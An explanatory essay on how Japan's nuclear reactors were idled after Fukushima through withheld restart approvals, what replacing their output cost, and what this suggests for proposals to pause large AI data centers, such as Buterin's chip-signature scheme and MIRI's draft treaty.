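# Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima as a precedent for pausing AI data centers

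## Japan's reactors before 2011 and the idea of a compute pause

Japan gradually shut down its entire fleet of nuclear reactors after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011. The fleet had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and by May 2012 it supplied none. By late 2026, only 15 of the original 54 reactors had returned to service and 21 had closed permanently. The other 18 were idle, but their owners had not retired them and could in principle run them again.

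The shutdown has recently become relevant to AI policy as well. Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to be able to temporarily shut down the data centers where AI systems are trained and run. No one has experience doing this on a large scale, but Japan has a good deal of experience taking an expensive, widely used technology out of service for safety reasons and then trying to bring it back.

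### The fleet in March 2011

Japan had 54 reactors at 17 sites, with a combined capacity of 47.5 gigawatts, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. The reactors generated 29% of the country's electricity in 2009, and the government planned to raise that share to 41% by 2017 and 50% by 2030.

Japan built so many reactors because it has very little oil, gas or coal of its own and imports about 90% of its energy. In 1974, a year after the first oil shock, oil still generated 66% of its electricity, and the government responded with a large reactor program. Japan imports its uranium too, but a reactor runs for more than a year on one load, so an interrupted shipment matters far less than it does for a gas plant.

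No power line joins Japan to another country, so it can't import electricity in a shortage. Even within Honshu, the main island, power doesn't move freely. The grid runs at 50 hertz in the east, including Tokyo, and at 60 hertz in the west, including Osaka, because early power companies bought German equipment in the east and American equipment in the west. Power can cross between the two halves only through converter stations. The World Nuclear Association put their capacity at 1.2 gigawatts before later expansions, about the output of one large reactor, so power plants in the west could do little to relieve a shortage in Tokyo.

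Ten regional companies ran Japan's electricity system. Each generated electricity, owned the lines and sold to nearly everyone in its territory. The largest, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), served the capital and owned Fukushima Daiichi. Nine of the ten had reactors, and a separate company, Japan Atomic Power, sold them electricity from its own reactors. Large customers could legally switch suppliers, though few did, and households had no choice of supplier until April 2016. The government approved household rates that covered a company's allowed costs plus a fair return on its investment. A utility that built a costly plant could therefore expect its customers to pay for it over the following decades.

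### What a reactor does, and what it needs when it stops

In a nuclear plant, uranium atoms split and give off heat, which turns water into steam that drives a turbine and generator much like those in a coal plant. Japan has two reactor designs. In a boiling water reactor, the steam forms in the reactor vessel itself, while in a pressurized water reactor, the water in the vessel stays liquid and heats a second circuit, where the steam forms. All six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were boiling water reactors. The first 12 reactors to restart under the post-accident safety rules were all pressurized water reactors in western Japan, so their power could reach Tokyo only through the frequency converters.

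Uranium holds so much energy that a large reactor uses only a few tens of tonnes of fuel a year. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated in *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) that the large unit 6 reactor at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant could spare Japan about 1.3 million tons of liquefied natural gas a year. Fuel is thus a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Most of the money goes into building the plant, and much of the rest into staff, maintenance and taxes, which the owner owes whether or not the reactor runs. Stopping a gas plant saves its owner the price of the gas, but stopping a reactor saves its owner very little, and somebody has to pay for other fuel to replace the output.

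A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat is 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat output at the moment of shutdown, about 1% two hours later and roughly half a percent after a day. A reactor that makes 1 gigawatt of electricity produces about 3 gigawatts of heat at full power, so after a day it still produces about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Pumps have to keep cooling water moving past the fuel. Once workers remove the used fuel, it spends years in pools that also need cooling, so an idle plant still needs electricity and a crew around the clock.

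Reactors nonetheless shut down routinely, because Japanese law requires a periodic inspection after about 13 months of operation. Workers open the reactor vessel, replace part of the fuel and test the equipment, which usually takes a few months. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry association, reports in *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) that Ohi-4, on the Sea of Japan coast, stopped on March 4, 2026, generated power again on May 28 and returned to commercial operation on June 22.

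The last two dates differ because a reactor returns to service in stages. Operators start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid, and enter commercial operation only after final checks. News reports tend to call the first stage the restart, and the later stages can be delayed. When Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026) appeared on January 21, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was due to enter commercial operation by the end of February. TEPCO had to begin the start-up again on February 9 and supplied the grid from February 16. It then stopped to investigate the generating equipment, and reached commercial operation on April 16.

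On the morning of the 2011 earthquake, 37 of the 54 reactors were running. Most of the others were in periodic inspection, but some had been shut down for much longer. Three of the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had not run since an earthquake struck the plant in July 2007.

### The accident

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's northeast coast cut Fukushima Daiichi's connection to the grid. The three reactors then running shut down as designed, and diesel generators took over the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami some 14 meters high flooded most of the generators and the electrical switchgear. Decay heat boiled the water off the fuel, the fuel melted in all three reactors over the following days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The tsunami killed about 19,000 people along the coast. Much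 of the blame for the plant's failure fell on the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which was part of the economy ministry that also promoted nuclear power. Both the agency and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known for years about research suggesting that tsunamis could be bigger than the plant could withstand. In July 2012, a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made and that the regulator had come to serve the companies it supervised. That September, the new and formally independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the agency.

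### From 54 reactors to 15

Eleven reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*, most of the rest shut down for scheduled maintenance over the next 14 months and stayed off. Since July 2013, reactors have also had to meet new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) safety rules before restarting.

In the timeline below, the counts up to 2013 show how many reactors were running. From 2015, they show the cumulative number that had returned to commercial operation, using the dates recorded by JAIF.

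| Date | Event | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2011, before the earthquake | Normal operation | 37 running |
| March 11, 2011, after the earthquake | Eleven reactors shut down automatically | 26 running |
| May 5, 2012 | Tomari-3, the last one operating, stops | 0 running |
| July 2012 | Ohi-3 and Ohi-4 start up under provisional safety rules | 2 running |
| September 2013 | Both Ohi reactors stop for periodic inspection | 0 running |
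| September 2015 | Sendai-1 is the first to return under the 2013 rules | 1 restarted |
| July 2018 | Genkai-4 returns | 9 restarted |
| October 2023 | Takahama-2 returns | 12 restarted |
| January 2025 | Shimane-2 returns | 14 restarted |
| April 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 returns, TEPCO's first | 15 restarted |
| December 2026 | Eighteen operable reactors remain idle | 15 restarted |

At least three of the 15 restarted reactors were off for periodic inspection on August 7, 2026. Counting 15 restarts out of 33 reactors also slightly overstates the recovery, because it leaves out the 21 that closed. By JAIF's figures, the restarted units have a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, out of 33.1 for all 33. In 2024, before the latest two entered commercial operation, nuclear power supplied 9% of Japan's electricity, according to the EIA, less than a third of its old share. The owners of eight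 of the 18 idle reactors have never applied to the NRA, so further restarts depend on more than the regulator finishing its work.

### What a compute pause is

Companies build and run today's leading AI systems in large data centers filled with accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic that AI requires. AI developers call this processing capacity "compute" and use it for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers through an enormous quantity of calculations. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Here, a "compute pause" means a temporary, government-ordered halt or deep cut in the use of large AI data centers. It could stop both training and inference.

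The clearest proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His January 5, 2025 post *d/acc* responds to AI safety researchers who object that if dangerously capable AI is only a few years away, building defensive technology won't be enough, and somebody has to slow the development of dangerous AI. Buterin first proposes legal liability for the harm that AI does. If something more "muscular" proves necessary, the fallback is a pause, in which the world would have the ability to cut available compute by roughly 90-99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

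Buterin also sketches a mechanism in which each industrial-scale AI chip would carry a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so nobody could keep a favored data center running while the others shut down. Buterin prefers this to a legal order because governments would be tempted to exempt their own militaries. The scheme would not cover consumer devices, which is one reason it couldn't last. Buterin expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later, and calls the idea a temporary stopgap.

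The second proposal, which is longer and in one respect goes less far, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty restates its view that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 and sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic unit of computer arithmetic. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need inspectors' approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to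 be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft sets the limit at that size because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Existing models could keep running under this draft, so most data centers would stay open. But under Article VII, if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the owner must power it off and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. This exception could apply to a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues think that current technology leaves a choice between keeping inspectors permanently on site and keeping chips powered off until better monitoring exists. They rely on an estimate that robust monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. They considered shutting off or destroying all AI chips and decided that the extra safety was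 not clearly worth the loss. The agreement has no end date. They expect it might have to last decades, and they suggest lifting it when, among other things, AI safety research has a record of success several years long.

Neither proposal cites Japan's idled reactors as a precedent. Buterin doesn't mention Japan. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions Japan as a party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of warships, and mentions nuclear plants as places that inspectors already visit. Scher and colleagues use arms-control agreements as their models, which makes sense because their main concern is cheating.

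Arms control offers less guidance on what happens to a civilian industry during a pause. Navies scrapped warships under the 1922 treaty, so nobody had to keep those ships seaworthy or decide when they could sail again. A pause leaves the equipment in place and its owners in debt. Somebody has to pay the owners or let them fail, keep the equipment usable, replace its output, and settle who may declare it safe. Both proposals give little detail on these points. Japan had to deal with all of them, with no agreed end date and while its plants still incurred fixed costs. Buterin's pause would last one or two years; the first Japanese reactor to return under the new rules entered commercial operation four and a half years after the accident.

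## How the reactors stopped without a general shutdown order

No statute, court ruling or cabinet order closed Japan's reactors as a group. In May 2011, the prime minister asked one company to stop one plant, and the company agreed. Nearly every other reactor still running after the earthquake ran until its next periodic inspection, shut down for it as usual, and then stayed off because its operator could not get approval to restart it.

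Periodic inspections gave officials a regular chance to withhold approval to restart. In 2011, a reactor needed a certificate from the economy ministry to return to commercial operation after an inspection. By custom, the operator also waited for the host town and prefecture to agree. If any of them withheld approval, the reactor stayed idle even though its license was valid. Because each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, withholding approvals for a little over a year was enough to shut down the whole fleet.

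### Fourteen months from 37 reactors to none

JAIF's January 2012 status table, *日本の原子力発電所の運転状況（福島事故以降の推移）*, lists 37 reactors running when the earthquake struck. These include Tomari-3 and Ohi-1, which were in test operation at the end of an inspection and were supplying the grid but did not yet have a certificate. Eleven reactors shut down automatically, but one of them, Onagawa-2, was only starting up and wasn't among the 37, so 27 were left running.

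The counts below follow those 27 reactors and include any in test operation. They come from the same table and from JAIF's July 2012 and earlier editions, beginning with *日本の原子力発電所（福島事故前後の運転状況）* (2011).

| Date | Running | Reactors that had stopped since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2011, after the earthquake | 27 | |
| May 10, 2011 | 22 | Ohi-3, Tomari-1, Ikata-3, Tsuruga-2, Sendai-1 |
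| July 23, 2011 | 16 | Hamaoka-4 and 5, Mihama-3, Ohi-1 and 4, Takahama-4 |
| September 5, 2011 | 11 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 and 7, Tomari-2, Sendai-2, Ikata-1 |
| January 25, 2012 | 4 | Takahama-2, Genkai-1 and 4, Ohi-2, Mihama-2, Ikata-2, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 5 |
| March 26, 2012 | 1 | Shimane-2, Takahama-3, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
| May 5, 2012 | 0 | Tomari-3 |

Twenty-two of the 27 reactors stopped for scheduled inspections, and the two Hamaoka reactors stopped at the government's request. The other three stopped because of faults. Tsuruga-2 had leaking fuel, Ohi-1 lost pressure in a cooling-system tank, and Mihama-2 had a leaking valve ten days before its inspection began.

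The case of Genkai-4 shows that the obstacle was restarting after an inspection. The reactor shut down automatically on October 4, 2011, after a fault signal from its turbine system. Because it was between inspections, its owner could restart it, and JAIF records it generating power on November 2, while reactors that had gone in for inspection were still waiting. It stopped for its own inspection on December 25 and did not return to commercial operation until July 2018.

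Tomari-3 and Ohi-1 make an even closer comparison, since both were in test operation on the day of the accident. Tomari-3 kept running, received its certificate on August 17, 2011, and ran for almost nine more months. Ohi-1 had its tank problem on July 16, before it had a certificate, and its operators shut it down. It never ran again, and its owner retired it in 2018.

The fleet's output fell gradually, from 68% of its continuous full-power output in 2010 to 58% in March 2011, 21% that September, 10% in January 2012 and zero that June. Power companies therefore had months to find other fuel and bring old plants back into use. By July 2011, they had drawn up plans for a summer in which no reactor returned from inspection. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, reported in *Last Japanese reactor in outage* that the inspection of Tomari-3, the last reactor to stop, would take about 71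 days and that nobody could say when it would run again. Japan had last been without nuclear power in 1970.

### The request to stop Hamaoka

The government singled out only one plant, Hamaoka, on the Pacific coast southwest of Tokyo. Chubu Electric Power, the regional utility for the Nagoya area, owned it. Two of the plant's five reactors had already closed permanently. Hamaoka-4 and 5 were running, and Hamaoka-3 was in periodic inspection. On April 28, 2011, Chubu said it planned to restart Hamaoka-3 in July to help meet summer demand.

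On the evening of May 6, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked Chubu to stop all three reactors. He cited a government estimate of an 87% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would strike the region within 30 years, and wanted them kept off until Chubu had built a seawall and finished other long-term protection. The same day, the economy ministry announced that it had found the emergency safety measures introduced after the accident properly in place at the country's nuclear plants. Chubu had therefore broken no rule that could justify closing the plant.

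A reporter asked Kan about the legal basis. According to the transcript published by the Prime Minister's office, Kan replied that there was no legal basis for an order: "I have simply made a request." Asked what he would do if Chubu refused, he said he would keep trying to persuade the company.

Chubu's board met on Saturday, May 7, without reaching a decision, then agreed to Kan's request on Monday. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* describes Chubu as complying without accepting the reason. The company had studied records of past tsunamis and found that the worst followed an earthquake in 1854. Its simulations put the highest water at 6 meters above sea level, and the plant stood at 6 to 8 meters, behind sand dunes 10 to 15 meters high. After Fukushima, though, a company's assurance that no larger tsunami had occurred was less convincing. In its statement, *Measures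 to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka* (2011), Chubu wrote that nuclear power depends on public trust and that Kan's request reflected growing unease. Hamaoka-4 stopped on May 13 and Hamaoka-5 the next day.

If Chubu had refused the request, the two running reactors could probably have stayed on through the summer. World Nuclear News found no precedent for a politician ordering the closure of a plant that met the regulator's rules, or pressing the regulator to suspend it. But the reactors would soon have had to stop for periodic inspection. In JAIF's July 2012 table, inspection formally started on January 25, 2012, at Hamaoka-4 and on March 22 at Hamaoka-5. If the inspections would have started then anyway, the request brought the shutdowns forward by about eight and ten months, respectively. To restart, both reactors would then have needed the same approvals as every other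 reactor in Japan, which Hamaoka-3 was already waiting for.

Refusing would thus have kept Chubu's reactors running for only one more summer and part of a winter, and it would have meant a public fight with the government that approved the company's household rates. GEPR's *At the Mercy of Politics* (2012), a report on the plant from a Japanese energy-policy site, says that no company could refuse such a request, which seems right. Chubu later built a wall 22 meters high and 1.6 kilometers long. The reactors have still not restarted, and the NRA's review of them broke down over falsified earthquake data.

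### The stress tests of July 2011

In June 2011, the government still expected other reactors to restart under the existing rules. On June 18, the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, asked for restarts, saying that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator inside his ministry, had checked the plants and found them safe. The mayor of Genkai, a town in southwestern Japan, agreed to a restart there.

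On July 6, Kan told parliament that the public was unlikely to accept restarts under the existing rules alone. Reporters then spent much of an afternoon asking Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, whether the June request still stood. Edano said the government was still examining the possibilities and had reached no conclusion, according to the official transcript, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)* (2011).

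Five days later, Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011), in *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*, announced a new assessment modeled on Europe's stress tests. Goshi Hosono was the minister in charge of the accident response. The three ministers wrote that the reactors in periodic inspection were already safe under existing law, but they wanted the extra tests because many people still doubted NISA's assurances.

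There were two stages:

- The first applied to reactors that had finished the work of a periodic inspection and were ready to start. It would inform the decision on whether each could restart.
- The second was a broader assessment of all reactors, and would inform the decision on whether those in operation could continue.

In the first stage, the operator used computer models to find out how much larger an earthquake or tsunami the plant could withstand than its designers had assumed. The calculation started from bad conditions, such as a reactor at full power with its used-fuel pools full, according to the World Nuclear Association. Engineers then followed an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether each safety system works or fails, to see which sequences ended in damaged fuel. The second stage covered more extreme events, including several disasters at once, to identify "cliff edges,"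 points past which a serious accident becomes unavoidable.

The first stage measured spare safety margin. In their announcement, the ministers did not specify how much margin was enough or set a deadline. NISA would check the operator's results, and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate advisory body, would then check NISA's work. Edano said the government couldn't hurry the NSC without undermining the independence that was the reason for involving it. The prime minister and three other ministers would make the final decision.

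Even their approval wasn't enough in practice. At a July 12 press conference, Edano acknowledged that the law did not require the consent of local communities, but said that nothing in nuclear power moved forward without it (*Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)*, 2011). When a reporter asked whether a reactor that met the legal standards but did badly on the new test could be kept offline, Edano replied that "this is not a legal matter."

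So an operator could complete the first stage and be no closer to a restart. By July 19, 2012, a year after the announcement, operators had submitted results for 22 reactors. NISA had finished reviewing three of these and sent them to the NSC, which had confirmed two. The third, for Ikata-3, had been with the NSC since March. Local leaders also doubted the tests. In July 2011, Fukui prefecture, which hosts the Ohi plant, was already asking for new safety standards, because a computer assessment of existing equipment didn't by itself require anyone to build anything.

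In September 2012, the NRA replaced both institutions reviewing the tests, NISA and the NSC. NISA finished reviewing another six reactors that month. The NRA received the findings but announced in October that it would carry out its own safety assessments, under guidelines it had not yet written. The reviews of those six reactors had to start again under the new regulatory requirements of July 2013.

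### The exception at Ohi

The two reactors that got through, Ohi-3 and Ohi-4, belonged to Kansai Electric Power, the regional company for Osaka and Kyoto. This was the route for Ohi-3:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Kansai submits the stage-one results to NISA | October 28, 2011 |
| NISA reports to the NSC | February 13, 2012 |
| The NSC confirms the review | March 23, 2012 |
| Four ministers accept the reactor as safe | April 13, 2012 |
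| The mayor of Ohi consents | June 14, 2012 |
| JAIF records local consent as complete, and the ministers give final approval | June 16, 2012 |
| The reactor starts up | July 1, 2012 |
| The reactor supplies the grid | July 5, 2012 |

The technical reviews took almost five months and the political decisions nearly three more. Ohi-4 followed about two weeks behind, starting up on July 18.

To answer the demand for new standards, the government issued provisional safety criteria in April 2012, including 30 measures drawn from the accident. Yoshihiko Noda, who had succeeded Kan, said that the plant could now lose all its electricity supplies without damage to the reactor core. Kansai could restart the plant before finishing every improvement, as long as it committed to deadlines for the rest. By early April, it had completed 54 of 91 planned measures. A higher tsunami barrier was due in 2014,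 and an earthquake-resistant emergency office and filters for venting steam were due in 2015. Until the office was ready, staff would manage an emergency from a meeting room near the control room that could hold about 50 people.

On June 8, Noda argued publicly for restarting the reactors (*Press Conference by Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda*, 2012). He said the Kansai region faced an electricity shortfall of up to 15% that summer, and that blackouts would endanger lives and jobs. He rejected the compromise of running the reactors only for the summer, saying that imported fuel would keep raising electricity prices and a crisis in the Middle East could cut off Japan's oil. He called the restart his own judgment and took responsibility for it, but would proceed only once the host communities agreed. Ito (2012), in *Japan PM renews plea for nuclear restart*, noted that Noda stopped short of ordering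 the reactors back on.

About 4,000 people protested outside Noda's official residence as he spoke, according to the organizers' count in *Noda's restart call draws anti-nuclear activists' ire*, a newspaper report in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive. One activist, from near the Tomari plant, thought Noda should have tested whether the country could get through the summer without nuclear power. Noda's own party was split too. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reported on a petition arguing that most of the public wanted to manage by saving energy and using supplies more flexibly. The governor of neighboring Kyoto had rejected a restart in March, and the governor of Shiga had asked the government not to rush, but the government sought formal consent only from the host town and prefecture.

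When World Nuclear News published *Ohi reactors cleared for restart*, it expected more approvals soon, but none came. Noda had said he would judge every other plant individually, and within three months the NRA had taken over that job.

The two Ohi reactors were also an exception to the next set of rules, which took effect on July 8, 2013. The NRA had inspected the plant in advance, found no serious problem, and let both reactors run until their periodic inspections that September. Kansai applied for approval under the new rules on the first possible day, while both were still operating. Ohi-3 stopped in early September and Ohi-4 on September 15, the day after some 9,000 people marched in Tokyo for an end to nuclear power. During the shutdown, the reactors were subject to a long safety review and a court case. The NRA gave its approval in May 2017, and the reactors returned to commercial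 operation in April and June 2018.

Japan's first period without nuclear power lasted two months, from May 5 to July 5, 2012. The second lasted almost two years, until Sendai-1 restarted in August 2015, and had a firmer legal basis. Parliament had amended the reactor law in 2012, so reactors had to meet binding requirements before restarting. In the first period, the obstacle to restarting was an extra test that the ministers themselves described as going beyond the law.

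### Whether anyone chose a full shutdown

The shutdown can be described as a long series of separate refusals. Nobody in Kan's or Noda's government announced that every reactor should stop by a certain date. Kaieda asked for restarts, and Noda used political capital to push for two of them. The refusals began before any national policy supported them. Between the earthquake and the announcement of the stress tests four months later, no reactor restarted after an inspection, although the existing rules allowed it. Concern among local governments seems to have been enough to prevent restarts.

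However, I don't think that description fits what happened after July 2011. The ministers imposed the same new condition on every reactor in periodic inspection, and Edano confirmed that it would apply to future inspections too. They knew that this might delay restarts and leave the country short of power. *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011) records that reporters asked about both delayed restarts and shortages in the coming winter, and that Edano answered that safety and public confidence came first. Anyone with a list of inspection dates could work out when the last reactor would stop. At Genkai, the mayor had already agreed to a restart when the national government changed its position.

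Ohi shows the limits of that government's power. Ministers alone could keep a reactor off, but to restart one they needed a favorable technical review and the agreement of a mayor and a governor. Because so many parties could refuse, a policy of extra caution was enough to cause a full shutdown that no one had explicitly adopted. Even under the government elected in December 2012, which wanted reactors restarted, the second full shutdown lasted almost two years.

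Withholding approval was also legally easier than ordering a closure. Edano acknowledged that a binding order would need a basis in law, which the government didn't have. Germany instead closed reactors by law in 2011. A government planning a compute pause would face the same choice, except that data centers have no compulsory annual shutdown after which it could refuse permission to restart. Buterin's proposed chips would create a similar opportunity, because they would need new signatures every week and the signatories could pause them by declining to sign.

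## Replacing the lost electricity and paying for the fuel

For the first few years, Japan made up for its idled reactors mainly by burning more gas and oil in power plants it already had, and by using less electricity. Solar power became important later. After the first weeks, supply held, even in 2014, when no reactor ran all year. The fuel was expensive, though. The economy ministry, METI, put the extra cost in the worst year at 3.6 trillion yen, or about $35 billion. Its most persistent critics put it at 2.4 trillion. (Fiscal years here are Japanese ones, which run from April to March, so fiscal 2010 ended three weeks after the earthquake.)

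### The blackouts of March 2011

Japan's rolling blackouts came before the nuclear fleet shut down. From March 14 to 28, 2011, TEPCO cut power to parts of its territory in turn, for about three hours at a time. The earthquake had stopped seven of its reactors, all in Fukushima, and with the tsunami had damaged several of its coal, oil and gas plants along the same coast. Western Japan could send little power because its grid runs at a different frequency and the converters between the two grids had limited capacity.

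During the rolling blackouts, 27 reactors were still running, including four of TEPCO's own at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The blackouts were therefore caused by the earthquake and tsunami, not by keeping sound reactors off. They stopped once the weather warmed and TEPCO had repaired some of its plants, and they did not return as the remaining reactors shut down.

### Old plants, gas and oil

Before 2011, the power companies ran their coal plants most of the time and used gas and oil plants to meet changes in demand. Oil was the most expensive fuel, so some oil plants ran only at peak hours and others were mothballed. When the reactors shut down, the companies had a lot of unused capacity.

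According to the Cabinet Secretariat (2011), TEPCO and its northern neighbor, Tohoku Electric, repaired damaged plants, restarted long-idle ones, installed emergency gas turbines and encouraged customers to generate their own power. In central and western Japan, which the earthquake had not damaged, the estimated margin at the peak hour was only 1%.

A government supply review of May 2012 lists the measures for that summer. Reactors that had finished their inspections stayed off, and the power companies postponed inspections at all but one of the thermal plants where they could. The postponements added 1.7 gigawatts to the forecast made in July 2011. Restarting mothballed plants added about 1 gigawatt compared with the year before, and getting more output from existing units added another. The reviewers saw little room for more emergency generators.

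This strained the equipment. METI's count of unplanned stops at thermal plants during the summer and winter months rose from 483 in fiscal 2010 to 590 in fiscal 2012, then fell to 561. At plants more than 40 years old, stops rose from 101 to 169 over the three years, while those plants' share of thermal capacity grew from 10% to 20%. But nearly all the stops were too minor for the companies to have to report them to the safety authorities. Many were precautions, such as shutting a unit down to check an odd noise.

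Coal replaced little of the lost nuclear output because coal plants were already heavily used. The ministry estimated that in fiscal 2012, liquefied natural gas (LNG) replaced 125 terawatt-hours of nuclear output, oil 119 and coal only 15. Two years later, gas had taken over much of oil's share, replacing 192 terawatt-hours compared with oil's 68. Japan's LNG imports rose by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2013, based on figures from Nei (2014) in *Energy in Japan*.

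Fossil fuels generated 62% of Japan's electricity in fiscal 2010 and 88% in fiscal 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan continues to count cost of idled reactors*. The 2013 share was higher than the 76% in 1973, so Japan depended more on imported fuel than it had before its big reactor program.

### Saving power

In the summer of 2011, the government restricted electricity use by law for the first time since the 1970s. Large customers of TEPCO and Tohoku Electric had to cut their peak use by 15% from the previous summer or face a fine. Households and small firms had the same target without the penalty. Carmakers closed their factories on Thursdays and Fridays and ran them at weekends, when offices used less power. In the west, Kansai Electric asked its customers for voluntary cuts of more than 10%.

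By the summer of 2013, the government was asking people to save power without setting a numerical target. The request still worked fairly well. According to a METI report from October 2013, the power companies' peak demands that summer totaled 161 gigawatts, about 5 less than forecast. The ministry attributed 3.2 gigawatts of the difference to people using less lighting and air conditioning than it had expected, and most of the rest to a weaker economy. The smallest reserve margin was 4.0%, in the Nagoya area, compared with the 3% that the ministry considers the minimum. The companies also had thermal plants they did not need to run.

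However, the two Ohi reactors were still running that summer. Together they produced about 2.4 gigawatts, roughly twice Kansai Electric's margin of 1.2 gigawatts. The first summer without any reactors was 2014, after the companies had had three years to prepare.

The northern island of Hokkaido had a harder problem. Its forecast margin of 7.2% for February 2014 looked comfortable, but on such a small grid that was only about 0.4 gigawatts. Breakdowns there had at one point taken out 1.37 gigawatts in the winter of fiscal 2010, and the link to the main island could carry only limited power. Because a winter blackout in Hokkaido could kill people, the ministry's committee wanted to keep a numerical savings target for that region alone.

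Many of the new habits lasted. In 2015, 63% of households in Kansai Electric's territory said they had saved power the previous winter, down from 67% two years earlier, and 93% of those who had saved power planned to continue. METI warned in its 2015 report on the surveys that few households know how much power they used in 2010, so their answers about how much they could comfortably save are partly guesses.

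### Lower demand and solar power

*How Japan has managed to substitute nuclear power* (Zissler, Kåberger and Lovins, 2017) compares Japan's electricity generation in fiscal 2015 with fiscal 2010. Nuclear output fell by 279 terawatt-hours and total generation by 133, while fossil generation rose by 100 and renewable generation by 45. By this count, lower demand made up for nearly half of the lost nuclear output and fossil fuels for just over a third.

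The comparison slightly overstates power saving, because the summer of 2010 was so hot that METI used it for years as its worst case. But the economy also grew by almost 5% over the period, and if electricity use had grown at the same rate, Japan would have needed another 57 terawatt-hours.

Solar power grew quickly after July 2012, when a feed-in tariff took effect. The tariff requires power companies to buy renewable electricity at a fixed price, and they recover the cost from their customers. At the peak hours of summer 2015, solar panels supplied 10.6 gigawatts, about twice what METI had forecast and as much as ten large reactors produce. They supplied nothing after dark, when winter demand peaks in much of the country.

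Renewables supplied 11% of electricity in fiscal 2013 and 23% in fiscal 2024, according to METI's *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation* (2026). Solar now supplies close to 10%. The fossil fuel share has fallen to 67.5%, still above its level before the accident. Purchases of renewable power under the feed-in tariff have reached 4.9 trillion yen.

### The ministry's estimate

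From 2012, METI published an estimate of the replacement fuel cost about twice a year. The calculation is simple:

**Replacement fuel cost = lost nuclear output × (cost of replacement fuel per kWh − cost of nuclear fuel per kWh)**

The ministry calculated the lost output by taking average nuclear generation in fiscal 2008 to 2010, 274.8 terawatt-hours a year, and subtracting what the reactors still produced. It then compared recent thermal generation with fiscal 2010 levels to work out how much of the gap each fuel had filled.

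In the October 2013 estimate for fiscal 2013, LNG replaced 132.7 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear power at 13 yen per kilowatt-hour, oil replaced 117.5 at 18 yen, and coal replaced 15.3 at 4 yen. The total was 265.5 terawatt-hours at an average of 14.7 yen per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear fuel would have cost about 1 yen, so the replacement fuel cost an extra 13.7 yen per kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 trillion yen in all.

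The table gives the ministry's estimates. The cost differences from fiscal 2012 to 2016 are calculated from its figures. The last column applies them to a single 1-gigawatt reactor with a capacity factor of 80%, so it would have produced 80% of its theoretical maximum, or 7 terawatt-hours a year.

| Fiscal year | Lost output (TWh) | Cost difference (yen per kWh) | Ministry's estimate (trillion yen) | Per idle 1 GW reactor (billion yen) |
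|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | | 2.3 | |
| 2012 | 259 | 11.9 | 3.1 | 83 |
| 2013 | 266 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 96 |
| 2014 | 275 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 86 |
| 2015 | 266 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 2016 | 265 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 34 |
| 2017 | | | 1.4 | |

The total for the seven years is about 17 trillion yen. The first year was cheaper because many reactors ran for part of it. After that, the lost output barely changed, so nearly all the change in yearly cost came from the price of fuel.

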